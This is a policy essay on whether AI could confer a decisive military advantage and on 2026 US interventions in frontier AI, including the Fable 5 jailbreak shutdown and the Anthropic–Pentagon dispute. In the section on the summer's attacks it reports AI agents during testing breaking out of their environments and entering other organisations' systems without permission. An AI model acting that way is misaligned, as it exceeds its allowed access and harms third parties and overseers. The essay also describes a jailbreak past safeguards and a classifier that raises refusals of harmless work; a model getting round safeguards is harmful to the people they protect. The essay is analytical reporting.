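A decisive advantage is a military lead so large that a rival can neither defend itself nor deter an attack. AI has not yet given targeting staffs, planners, cyber units or weapons laboratories anything close to that. But some people expect that it will, and a government that agrees has a reason to take control of AI developers before the capability exists.

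Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. His argument has four premises:

1. AI will take over the research that improves AI.
2. Progress will then be so fast that a lead of months becomes a large gap in capability.
3. The leader will use its better AI to invent new weapons or to defeat the ones its rival has.
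4. It will be able to use this advantage before the rival catches up.

The result is superintelligence, which here means AI far more capable than any person. The US government now officially uses the same word for AI in general.

Mitre (2025) gave a US Senate subcommittee a more cautious version in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, which draws on a RAND paper he co-wrote. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work, might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate in kind. It might also shift the balance of power more gradually as armed forces adopt it. His other three problems were amateurs building dangerous weapons, AI escaping human control, and a race that itself leads to war. Mitre wants the government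 to plan for all five but does not predict that any will happen.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. Someone who gives each a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all four are true at only 24 percent. A defense ministry would still take a 24 percent chance of being at a rival's mercy very seriously.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

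Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude leads when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It at least collaborates with people on more than 90 percent of the work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls these figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

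Models are also getting better at individual parts of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Choosing what to try next is harder to automate. In an internal Anthropic experiment, Claude matched a human researcher's judgment at difficult points 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

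But the 26 percent figure measures who does the work, not how fast research advances, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of research speed. Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain from speeding up part of a job, may explain why the two can differ. If the 26 percent took no time and the rest went no faster than before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If AI doubled the speed of 90 percent of the work, research would be 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as the formula would predict.

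The figure is also uncertain. Anthropic derived it from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that developers have no standard way to measure this, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate work done by AI. Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

However, METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined an Anthropic risk report from February, that research could accelerate substantially before AI can do all of it. METR also doubted the company's survey evidence, because people answer such surveys unreliably. Experts at a July 2025 workshop, described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration is, and some saw AI as just another software tool for researchers.

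The first premise is therefore already partly true. AI does a large share of the work at one leading developer, but the public evidence does not show research running many times faster, which Aschenbrenner's argument requires. The share rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months and could be very different after another six.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

Suppose one developer is five months ahead of its closest rival when its AI makes research ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made 50 months' worth of progress at today's pace. The rival will then speed up too, but its five-month delay will still leave it about four years behind, measured at today's pace.

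Aschenbrenner compares the effect to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says the US-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. A two-year lead would become a 20-year gap if research went ten times faster, while a five-month lead would require research to go 48 times faster to produce the same gap. This calculation assumes that fast progress continues for the whole period, which it might not if the easy discoveries run out or experiments need more chips than the developer has.

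Current leads look short. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the best American model led the best Chinese model by 2.7 percent in March 2026, and that the two countries' models had traded places at the top several times since early 2025. Abiri, a legal scholar, concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for an advantage that disappears in months.

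Models with similar average scores can differ greatly on the tasks that matter to an army. On the Zero Energy cyber range, for example, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. That difference matters much more to an attacker than a few percent on a general ranking. But a rival that reaches the same level a few months later can do the same, so the first state has a decisive advantage only if it gains something lasting during those months.

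Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a long lead partly for safety. He argues that with a two-year lead, it could stop for six months to make sure it can control its models, but with a two-month lead it would have no margin. Even a cautious government therefore has a reason to care about the size of its lead.

### From better models to better weapons

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to create a military mismatch like that of the Gulf War. He expects it to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, with robot factories producing billions of drones. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army in the Gulf War, but by his figures the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31 in a ground war that lasted 100 hours.

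However, the coalition had already built its weapons and trained its crews, while a state with a brilliant new design would still have to do both. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will do the physical work too. His third premise therefore depends on a revolution in manufacturing as well as software, and existing factories would have to build the first robots.

Cyberattacks are the main exception, since they need no new factories. A state that could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling its rival's sensors and communications would greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a while. The political scientist James Fearon concedes this in his chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), though he does not know whether the scenario is realistic. A country with neither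 nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally might then face something close to a decisive advantage. Fearon's main disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about countries that have one or the other.

### Nuclear deterrence

A nuclear-armed state deters attack if it can still destroy some of the attacker's cities after a surprise strike, even if its forces are smaller than the attacker's. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, but Fearon argues that its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To gain a decisive advantage over such a state, the attacker would have to destroy its weapons first, stop its leaders from using them, or shoot down nearly everything they launched.

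The attacker has to find the weapons before it can destroy them. Missile submarines hide in the ocean, and trucks carry other missiles from one hiding place to another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from many sensors, such as underwater microphones and satellites, and by predicting where a submarine or truck will go next. The attacker must then hit all the weapons at nearly the same time, before the other side can launch any that are left.

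Suppose the defender has 8 submarines and 60 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 50 percent chance of destroying all 68. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need to reduce its chance of missing each one to about 1 in 6,800. A single surviving submarine could carry enough warheads to destroy several cities.

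Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage. He expects better sensors to find even today's quietest submarines, and imagines millions of mouse-sized drones slipping into a rival state to locate and sabotage its nuclear forces. Fearon replies that thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, in an operation that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. The defender can also add decoys, keep bombers in the air and move its weapons at random. Fearon relays a suggestion that states could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. He also cites Edward Geist, who argues in a 2023 book that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any computer, however intelligent the software.

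An attacker might instead disable the command system so that the order to retaliate never arrives. A model that is excellent at finding software flaws makes this more plausible. The defender can isolate the system more thoroughly from outside networks and use codes that exist only on paper. A cyberattack would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. Fearon is not sure what a state could do about an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge, but he adds that a state facing such an AI might have several bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

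Missile defense would have to be almost perfect. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel, in which defenders reportedly intercepted 99 percent of 300 missiles. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through. He expects robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Attackers can respond with decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or weapons other than missiles. Russia, worried about American defenses, has worked on Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-armed torpedo.

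Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what AI could do. Aschenbrenner expects inventions that nobody can yet describe, such as a way to switch off nuclear weapons remotely. Fearon objects that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy can protect against it, so the debate has to start with what AI would struggle to do. They also disagree about time. Fearon's countermeasures work only if the defender notices the danger and adopts them before an attack. Decoys and paper codes might take months, but new submarines take many years.

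Fearon has the stronger case. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the defender's nuclear weapons, because a few surviving weapons would be enough to retaliate, and no leader could be confident of a plan that had never been tested. But if AI made these weapons even somewhat easier to find, it could frighten a state into building more warheads or preparing to launch sooner. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

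### Invention and adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, challenges the fourth premise. He argues that countries rise more by spreading a broadly useful technology through their whole economy than by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in advanced chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and standardized parts across American industry, helped by many ordinary mechanical engineers. On this view, a state should care more about how many hospitals, factories and army units can use a good model than about who trains the best one.

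Ding writes mainly about economic power over decades. Mitre, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, similarly argues that the history of military innovation suggests the ability to adopt a technology matters more than making the breakthrough. Maven, for example, ran for about nine years before the Pentagon ordered long-term funding for it. Even with a better model, commanders also have to change how they give orders and whom they trust.

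AI might be an exception, because a sufficiently capable model could do much of the adoption work itself by rewriting old software, training staff and designing new procedures. A small cyber unit could also use a model without waiting for the rest of the army. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might be enough on their own to give a state a decisive advantage, even before they are widely deployed, because they could hack and shut down older militaries. Ding's argument is therefore much stronger against an advantage from robot armies than against one from a sudden cyberattack.

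The kind of state control that makes sense also depends on whether invention or adoption decides the outcome. If invention does, a government has reason to gather the best researchers and chips into one project. But such a project could do harm if adoption is what matters, by keeping the best models away from the companies and officials who would learn to use them. Karl Mueller, who writes about deterrence in the same RAND collection, suggests that China might be content to let Americans reach AGI first if it expects to put the technology to better use.

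### Sabotage of a leading project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one state came close to dominance through AI, others would sabotage its project rather than risk defeat. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would attack because both would be destroyed. Barnett and Scher describe a similar scenario in which the threat of sabotage alone might be enough to slow AI development.

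Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage, missile strikes, assassinations and threats as ways a state could disrupt a rival's AI development. The targets could be data centers, chip factories, power supplies, researchers or the models themselves. States have considered or used most of these methods against other countries' nuclear programs.

The rival first has to know how advanced the project is. Satellites can find a large data center but cannot show what the model inside can do, and a model can gain dangerous skills through further training without anyone outside noticing. Barnett and Scher point out that security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Developers may not be able to keep their security between those limits, especially if fear of theft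 leads them to strengthen it.

Even with good spies, the rival would have trouble choosing when to attack. If it attacks early, it hits a commercial product that may never become dangerous. If it waits, the developer may have copied the weights to other sites, or the model may be good enough to help defend itself. Destroying a data center also leaves the researchers' knowledge intact, so the rival might have to attack again a year later. The faster AI research accelerates, the less time the rival has between too early and too late, so deterrence is least reliable in the situation Aschenbrenner describes.

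An attack could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. A missile strike on an American data center would be an attack on a nuclear-armed country. Covert sabotage is less provocative, but Mueller notes that a victim who cannot identify the attacker will find it hard to punish anyone. The attacker's leaders might then think they can get away with it, or the victim's leaders might retaliate against the wrong country. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in their sabotage scenario as high, but the risk of losing control of AI as medium, since development would be slower.

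The threat of sabotage also depends on rivals believing that AI could defeat them. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, a nuclear-armed state has much less to fear from a rival developing advanced AI first, and much less reason to attack. But Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than what it can actually do. A state could still attack because its leaders overestimate the threat.

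### Why the fear favors state protection

Theft undermines the second premise, because a rival with a copy of the leader's weights is no longer behind. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought security at American companies was so weak that China could steal their key research methods or model weights. China could then use a stolen model to speed up its own research, perhaps with less caution than the company it stole from. He therefore thinks the United States needs tighter security to stay ahead.

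Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack: making it less likely to succeed, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival, for example through openness or an agreement to share technology. Companies alone can manage only part of the first. They can restrict access to weights, keep copies of them in separate places and check their staff, but they have no missile defenses or spies in foreign governments. They cannot lawfully strike back at a country, and they would need their government's consent for most kinds of reassurance.

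A state that protects an AI developer can easily end up controlling it. Officials need to know which data centers and researchers matter most, and they may want to vet employees, decide where the models' weights are stored and keep foreign customers off certain machines. A company that depends on the government for warnings of attack would find it hard to refuse these demands. Officials could have reason to make them even if they doubt that AI will bring a decisive advantage, as long as they think a rival might believe it will.

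Officials who believe AI could give one state a decisive advantage may take stronger action. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in a series of RAND exercises about an imagined AI crisis, participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favored more aggressive government action.

Protection also has drawbacks. Mueller warns that security measures can slow a developer's research, and that an attacker can target whatever remains unprotected. A developer guarded by the military and staffed by people with security clearances also looks more like a weapons program to a rival, which will know less about what happens inside. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster over winning the race. A government that took this advice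 could still guard model weights closely, since a thief gains from them whoever is ahead, but it would have less reason to direct the research or hide its pace.

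## How capability demonstrations led to government intervention

Officials who fear a rival's decisive advantage still need a particular event to act on. In 2026 it was usually a capability demonstration, meaning a test, incident or operation that showed them what a model could do. Five steps lead from a demonstration to an intervention:

1. Someone shows what a model can do, deliberately or by accident.
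2. Officials learn of it, perhaps from the developer, a competitor or the news.
3. They decide whether the claim is credible and how serious it is.
4. An agency claims legal authority to act.
5. The agency chooses a remedy, which can be anything from a request to a ban.

In 2026, the United States had no settled arrangements for reporting problems with frontier models, inspecting the models, or ordering developers to fix or withdraw them, so officials improvised. In civil aviation, by contrast, an airline that finds a crack in a wing knows whom to tell, the regulator has engineers who can inspect the part, and the law lets the regulator order a repair or ground the fleet.

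### Mythos Preview and the June order

Anthropic itself made the first demonstration in April, when it announced that Mythos Preview could find software flaws that experts had missed for decades and combine them into working attacks. It gave the model to 12 American technology and finance companies so they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools. It then gave the model to about 40 more US software companies, in consultation with security agencies, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

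Officials therefore learned of Mythos Preview from its developer. Britain's AI Security Institute provided some independent evidence that month when it tested the model and found it ahead of every earlier one. However, in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, Masnick (2026) places Anthropic's warnings somewhere between marketing hype and proper caution, and reports that people in the industry thought the tool was good but "not magical".

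Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response, largely because he feared attacks on the financial system. Foreign governments and companies wanted the model too, and the administration approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, the firm named in some news reports, said there was no basis for linking it to China. By early June, the NSA was urging emergency export controls, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

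Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and security on May 21 but backed out hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI czar, David Sacks, had raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), calls the version he signed on June 2 "scaled-back". But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, says the same of the postponed draft. Unless there was an earlier, stronger draft, the delay seems to have changed the order little.

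The order was mainly meant to improve the second and third steps. Developers could voluntarily give officials access to a model before its release, with protections for trade secrets, and could ask whether an unfinished model counted as covered. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. But officials had 60 days, until August 1, to design the classified test and the voluntary framework, and Anthropic released its next model a week after Trump signed the order.

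The order also specified nothing for the fifth step, so a developer could still release a model that did alarmingly well on the test. The order's promise not to create mandatory licensing covers only the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. An agency could therefore still use one of those laws to issue a binding command to a company that expected oversight to be voluntary. Anthropic received such a command ten days after the order.

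### The Fable 5 shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had few safeguards and went only to vetted partners. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers that blocked requests resembling hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking skills of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources.

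At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios does not name the companies or describe what they reported.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited an unspecified national security threat and gave the company 90 minutes. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* places the 90 minutes after the formal order, which arrived at about 5:20 p.m. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief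 executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

The formal order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" anywhere, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

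The rule let Americans keep using both models but barred foreigners, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. The US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

The government lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls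 on June 30, and on July 1 the public regained access to Fable 5, which had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

### What the jailbreak showed

Anthropic disputed the danger from the start. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the findings as a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which followed two weeks of review, reported that the jailbreak had made the model identify several flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The first statement had not mentioned that code. But every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

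This is the right kind of comparison, though Anthropic had a stake in the result. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions a normal defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, but nothing suggests that most of them had seen the report.

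A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Officials could also argue that a mistaken shutdown can be reversed, while a successful attack on a bank may not be. That is a reasonable case for a pause of a few days while independent experts repeat the test, but a weaker one for an 18-day pause or for controls on Mythos 5, whose vetted users did not need a jailbreak.

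The nationality-based rule also did not fit the reported problem, because it would not have stopped an American criminal from using the same jailbreak as a foreign one. Any effect it had on American criminals came only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. The rule better fit Lutnick's stated fear of foreign military intelligence, but Anthropic says it was already keeping foreign adversaries out.

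The second, third and fifth steps failed. Officials heard about the jailbreak by chance on a call about another subject, they had no neutral body that could quickly check it, and they chose a remedy that shut out hundreds of millions of users. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that such a process lets one company's untested claim decide what the public can use. The fourth step was also doubtful, because the Commerce Department had never used this power over emerging technologies and lawyers dispute whether export law covers a model that users reach over the internet.

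Much of the evidence never became public. When Rasser wrote in late July, the technical details of the jailbreak were still unclear, and so was whether any third party had confirmed it. The June 12 letter had not been officially released, although Bloomberg had obtained it. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's testing center found its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but Anthropic's account is the only source for that finding. If it is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a shutdown.

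The specific terms of the settlement are also secret, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. In his June 30 letter, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The analysis adds that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the license back if Anthropic broke the terms or circumstances changed. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

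Beyond those three things, Anthropic publicly promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign its own staff to help test them, and set aside computing capacity for government research. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases, but the classifier makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

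On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request and called this a short-term step, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. For a few weeks, the government exercised something close to release authority over two competing developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, less than a month after Trump had disclaimed mandatory licensing.

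### The summer's attacks and the Accord

The third demonstration was unintended. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed that a model had reached beyond its environment during testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

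These incidents were easier to believe than the Fable jailbreak because the developers themselves admitted them. In the spring, officials had worried about people misusing a released model, but these models caused trouble during the developers' own tests. Requiring a license for foreign users or delaying release would not have prevented that. Preventing it requires better controls during training and testing.

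Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, this is the same document as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities that many reports mention. Each company promised that an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee would check its controls on its own models, which are the first layer of protection. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

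The incidents probably influenced the accord's wording. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies as agreeing to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which describes what had happened over the summer. But the same sentence in the accord covers biological and chemical threats, which the incidents did not involve. A voluntary agreement also suited the president, who opposed new AI regulation, and the companies, which wanted to avoid another letter like Lutnick's. Without drafts or testimony from the negotiators, outsiders cannot tell whether there would have been an accord if the attacks had not happened.

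There is less evidence that capability demonstrations led to the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump announced on October 4. He presented it as a follow-up to the Accord and said its purpose was to keep the United States ahead and protect Americans' interests, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Its leader, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." But the Force will also address the summer's problem by reviewing how companies report AI-related hacks and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

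### What the new texts and bodies can require

By December 2026, none of these measures had created a general duty to get federal permission before releasing a model.

| Text or body | What it can require of a developer | What happens if the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2 | Nothing; testing and early access are voluntary | No penalty under the order |
| Commerce letters of June 2026 | Anthropic must keep its commitments; the license requirement has ended | Commerce could bring back the license requirement, backed by criminal and civil penalties |
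| Accord, or Joint Commitment | Four layers of controls and audits, by promise only | Bad publicity, and perhaps action against a broken public promise |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing by itself; it reports and recommends | Its members may use their own agencies' powers |
| Justice Department task force | Nothing new; it coordinates enforcement | Prosecutors can act under existing law |

If a company broke its promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against it, because the agency can punish companies for deceiving the public. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that this gives the Accord some force. Cato, a libertarian think tank, also likes that companies choose their own auditors without government licensing. However, banks and shareholders have long experience with auditors who depend on their clients' fees, and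 such an auditor may hesitate to embarrass a developer.

The Force has 120 days to report, until about February 1, 2027. Besides Clayton, its leaders include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The Force can therefore influence AI companies before it recommends anything. Michael has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, issues export licenses, but after what happened in June, a developer would be unwise to dismiss the threat. In a second essay, the Cato Institute objects that no statute or published threshold defines failure to cooperate.

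The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. The task force will coordinate AI cases across the department and serve as the department's main contact with the Force, according to the National Law Review (2026). On request, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. Its targets include foreign states that misuse AI and companies that engage in fraud. It will write guidance on how to judge a company's compliance measures.

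### Who gains from a demonstration

Woodward and Rogoyski noted that a developer's warnings also serve as advertising. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in May, a month after it announced Mythos, though it is unclear how much the announcement helped. In June, the reputation these warnings had created made officials more willing to believe that a flaw in Fable 5 was serious. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products at will. The company therefore had a strong financial reason to settle, whether or not it thought the government was right. Other developers might learn from this to say less about what their models can do.

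OpenAI, Google and SpaceX stood to win customers while Fable 5 was offline. A warning from a competitor deserves extra checking, so it matters that nobody has named the five other companies. But competitors cannot count on gaining for long, since OpenAI's own release two weeks later was restricted.

Amazon's position is harder to interpret. It is a major investor in Anthropic and resells its models, so the shutdown cost it money. A warning is usually more believable when it hurts the person giving it. But hackers might attack the computers Amazon runs for banks and government agencies, and Rasser lists Amazon among the developers of frontier models. Jassy may not have expected a shutdown. Amazon has said only that governments often consult it about security risks.

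Agencies can also gain from intervention. The NSA, for example, could use early access to study a model's value for its own operations, and the Commerce Department gained a precedent for controlling a model that is already on sale. An agency that wants more power therefore has a reason to treat a demonstration as alarming, as does a developer that wants a sale.

### A threshold, a sales claim or a pretext

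To find out whether a model has crossed a real threshold, testers have to compare it with what attackers already have. Suppose a jailbroken model completes 40 of 50 hacking tasks. The jailbreak gives an attacker very little if a free public model completes 38 of the same tasks, but a great deal if the public model completes only five. The testers should have no stake in the result and should set the pass mark before they see the scores.

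Mythos Preview met much of this standard in AISI's tests, but the Fable jailbreak did not. The available evidence suggests that the jailbreak gave access to skills that were already common, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. It proposes to score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, since Anthropic called the technique relatively simple. The criteria are sensible, but a government should be able to change how much each one counts, because the companies drafting them will have their own products judged by them.

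Showing that the intervention was a pretext requires different evidence, about how officials treated one company compared with others. Anthropic had been in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon since early in the year, and Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity played a part. Lutnick's decision to restrict only Anthropic's models also looks suspicious, because Jassy had warned about every company's models. The official who spoke to Axios explained the decision by saying that no other model had passed the level set by Mythos. OpenAI's restricted release weakens the idea that the administration cared only about punishing Anthropic, though OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received a legal order.

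The settlement is mixed evidence about the government's motives. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked the jailbreak, which is consistent with a concern about security. But Anthropic also promised computing capacity and early access to future models, which have little to do with fixing a single flaw. Most likely, officials had a real fear about Mythos, acted hastily on weak evidence about Fable, and distrusted Anthropic too much to accept its reassurances. A technical assessment written before the letter went out could confirm or refute this, but Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence.

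## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses

The administration's distrust of Anthropic grew out of a contract negotiation. From fall 2025, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it lets agencies exclude the supplier's products. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote that they knew of no American company that had received this label before.

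### From classified work to an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work that it gets through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

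Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited the two disputed uses. Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon's promise to comply, because it could not see the military's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the contract on a military network.

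The dispute began when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traded draft contract language by email from December. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

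Amodei also argued his position publicly in a long essay in January and a New York Times interview in February. On February 24, he met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the government direct private industry for national defense.

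Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations of March 3 were narrower, barring Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon.

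### What the other developers accepted

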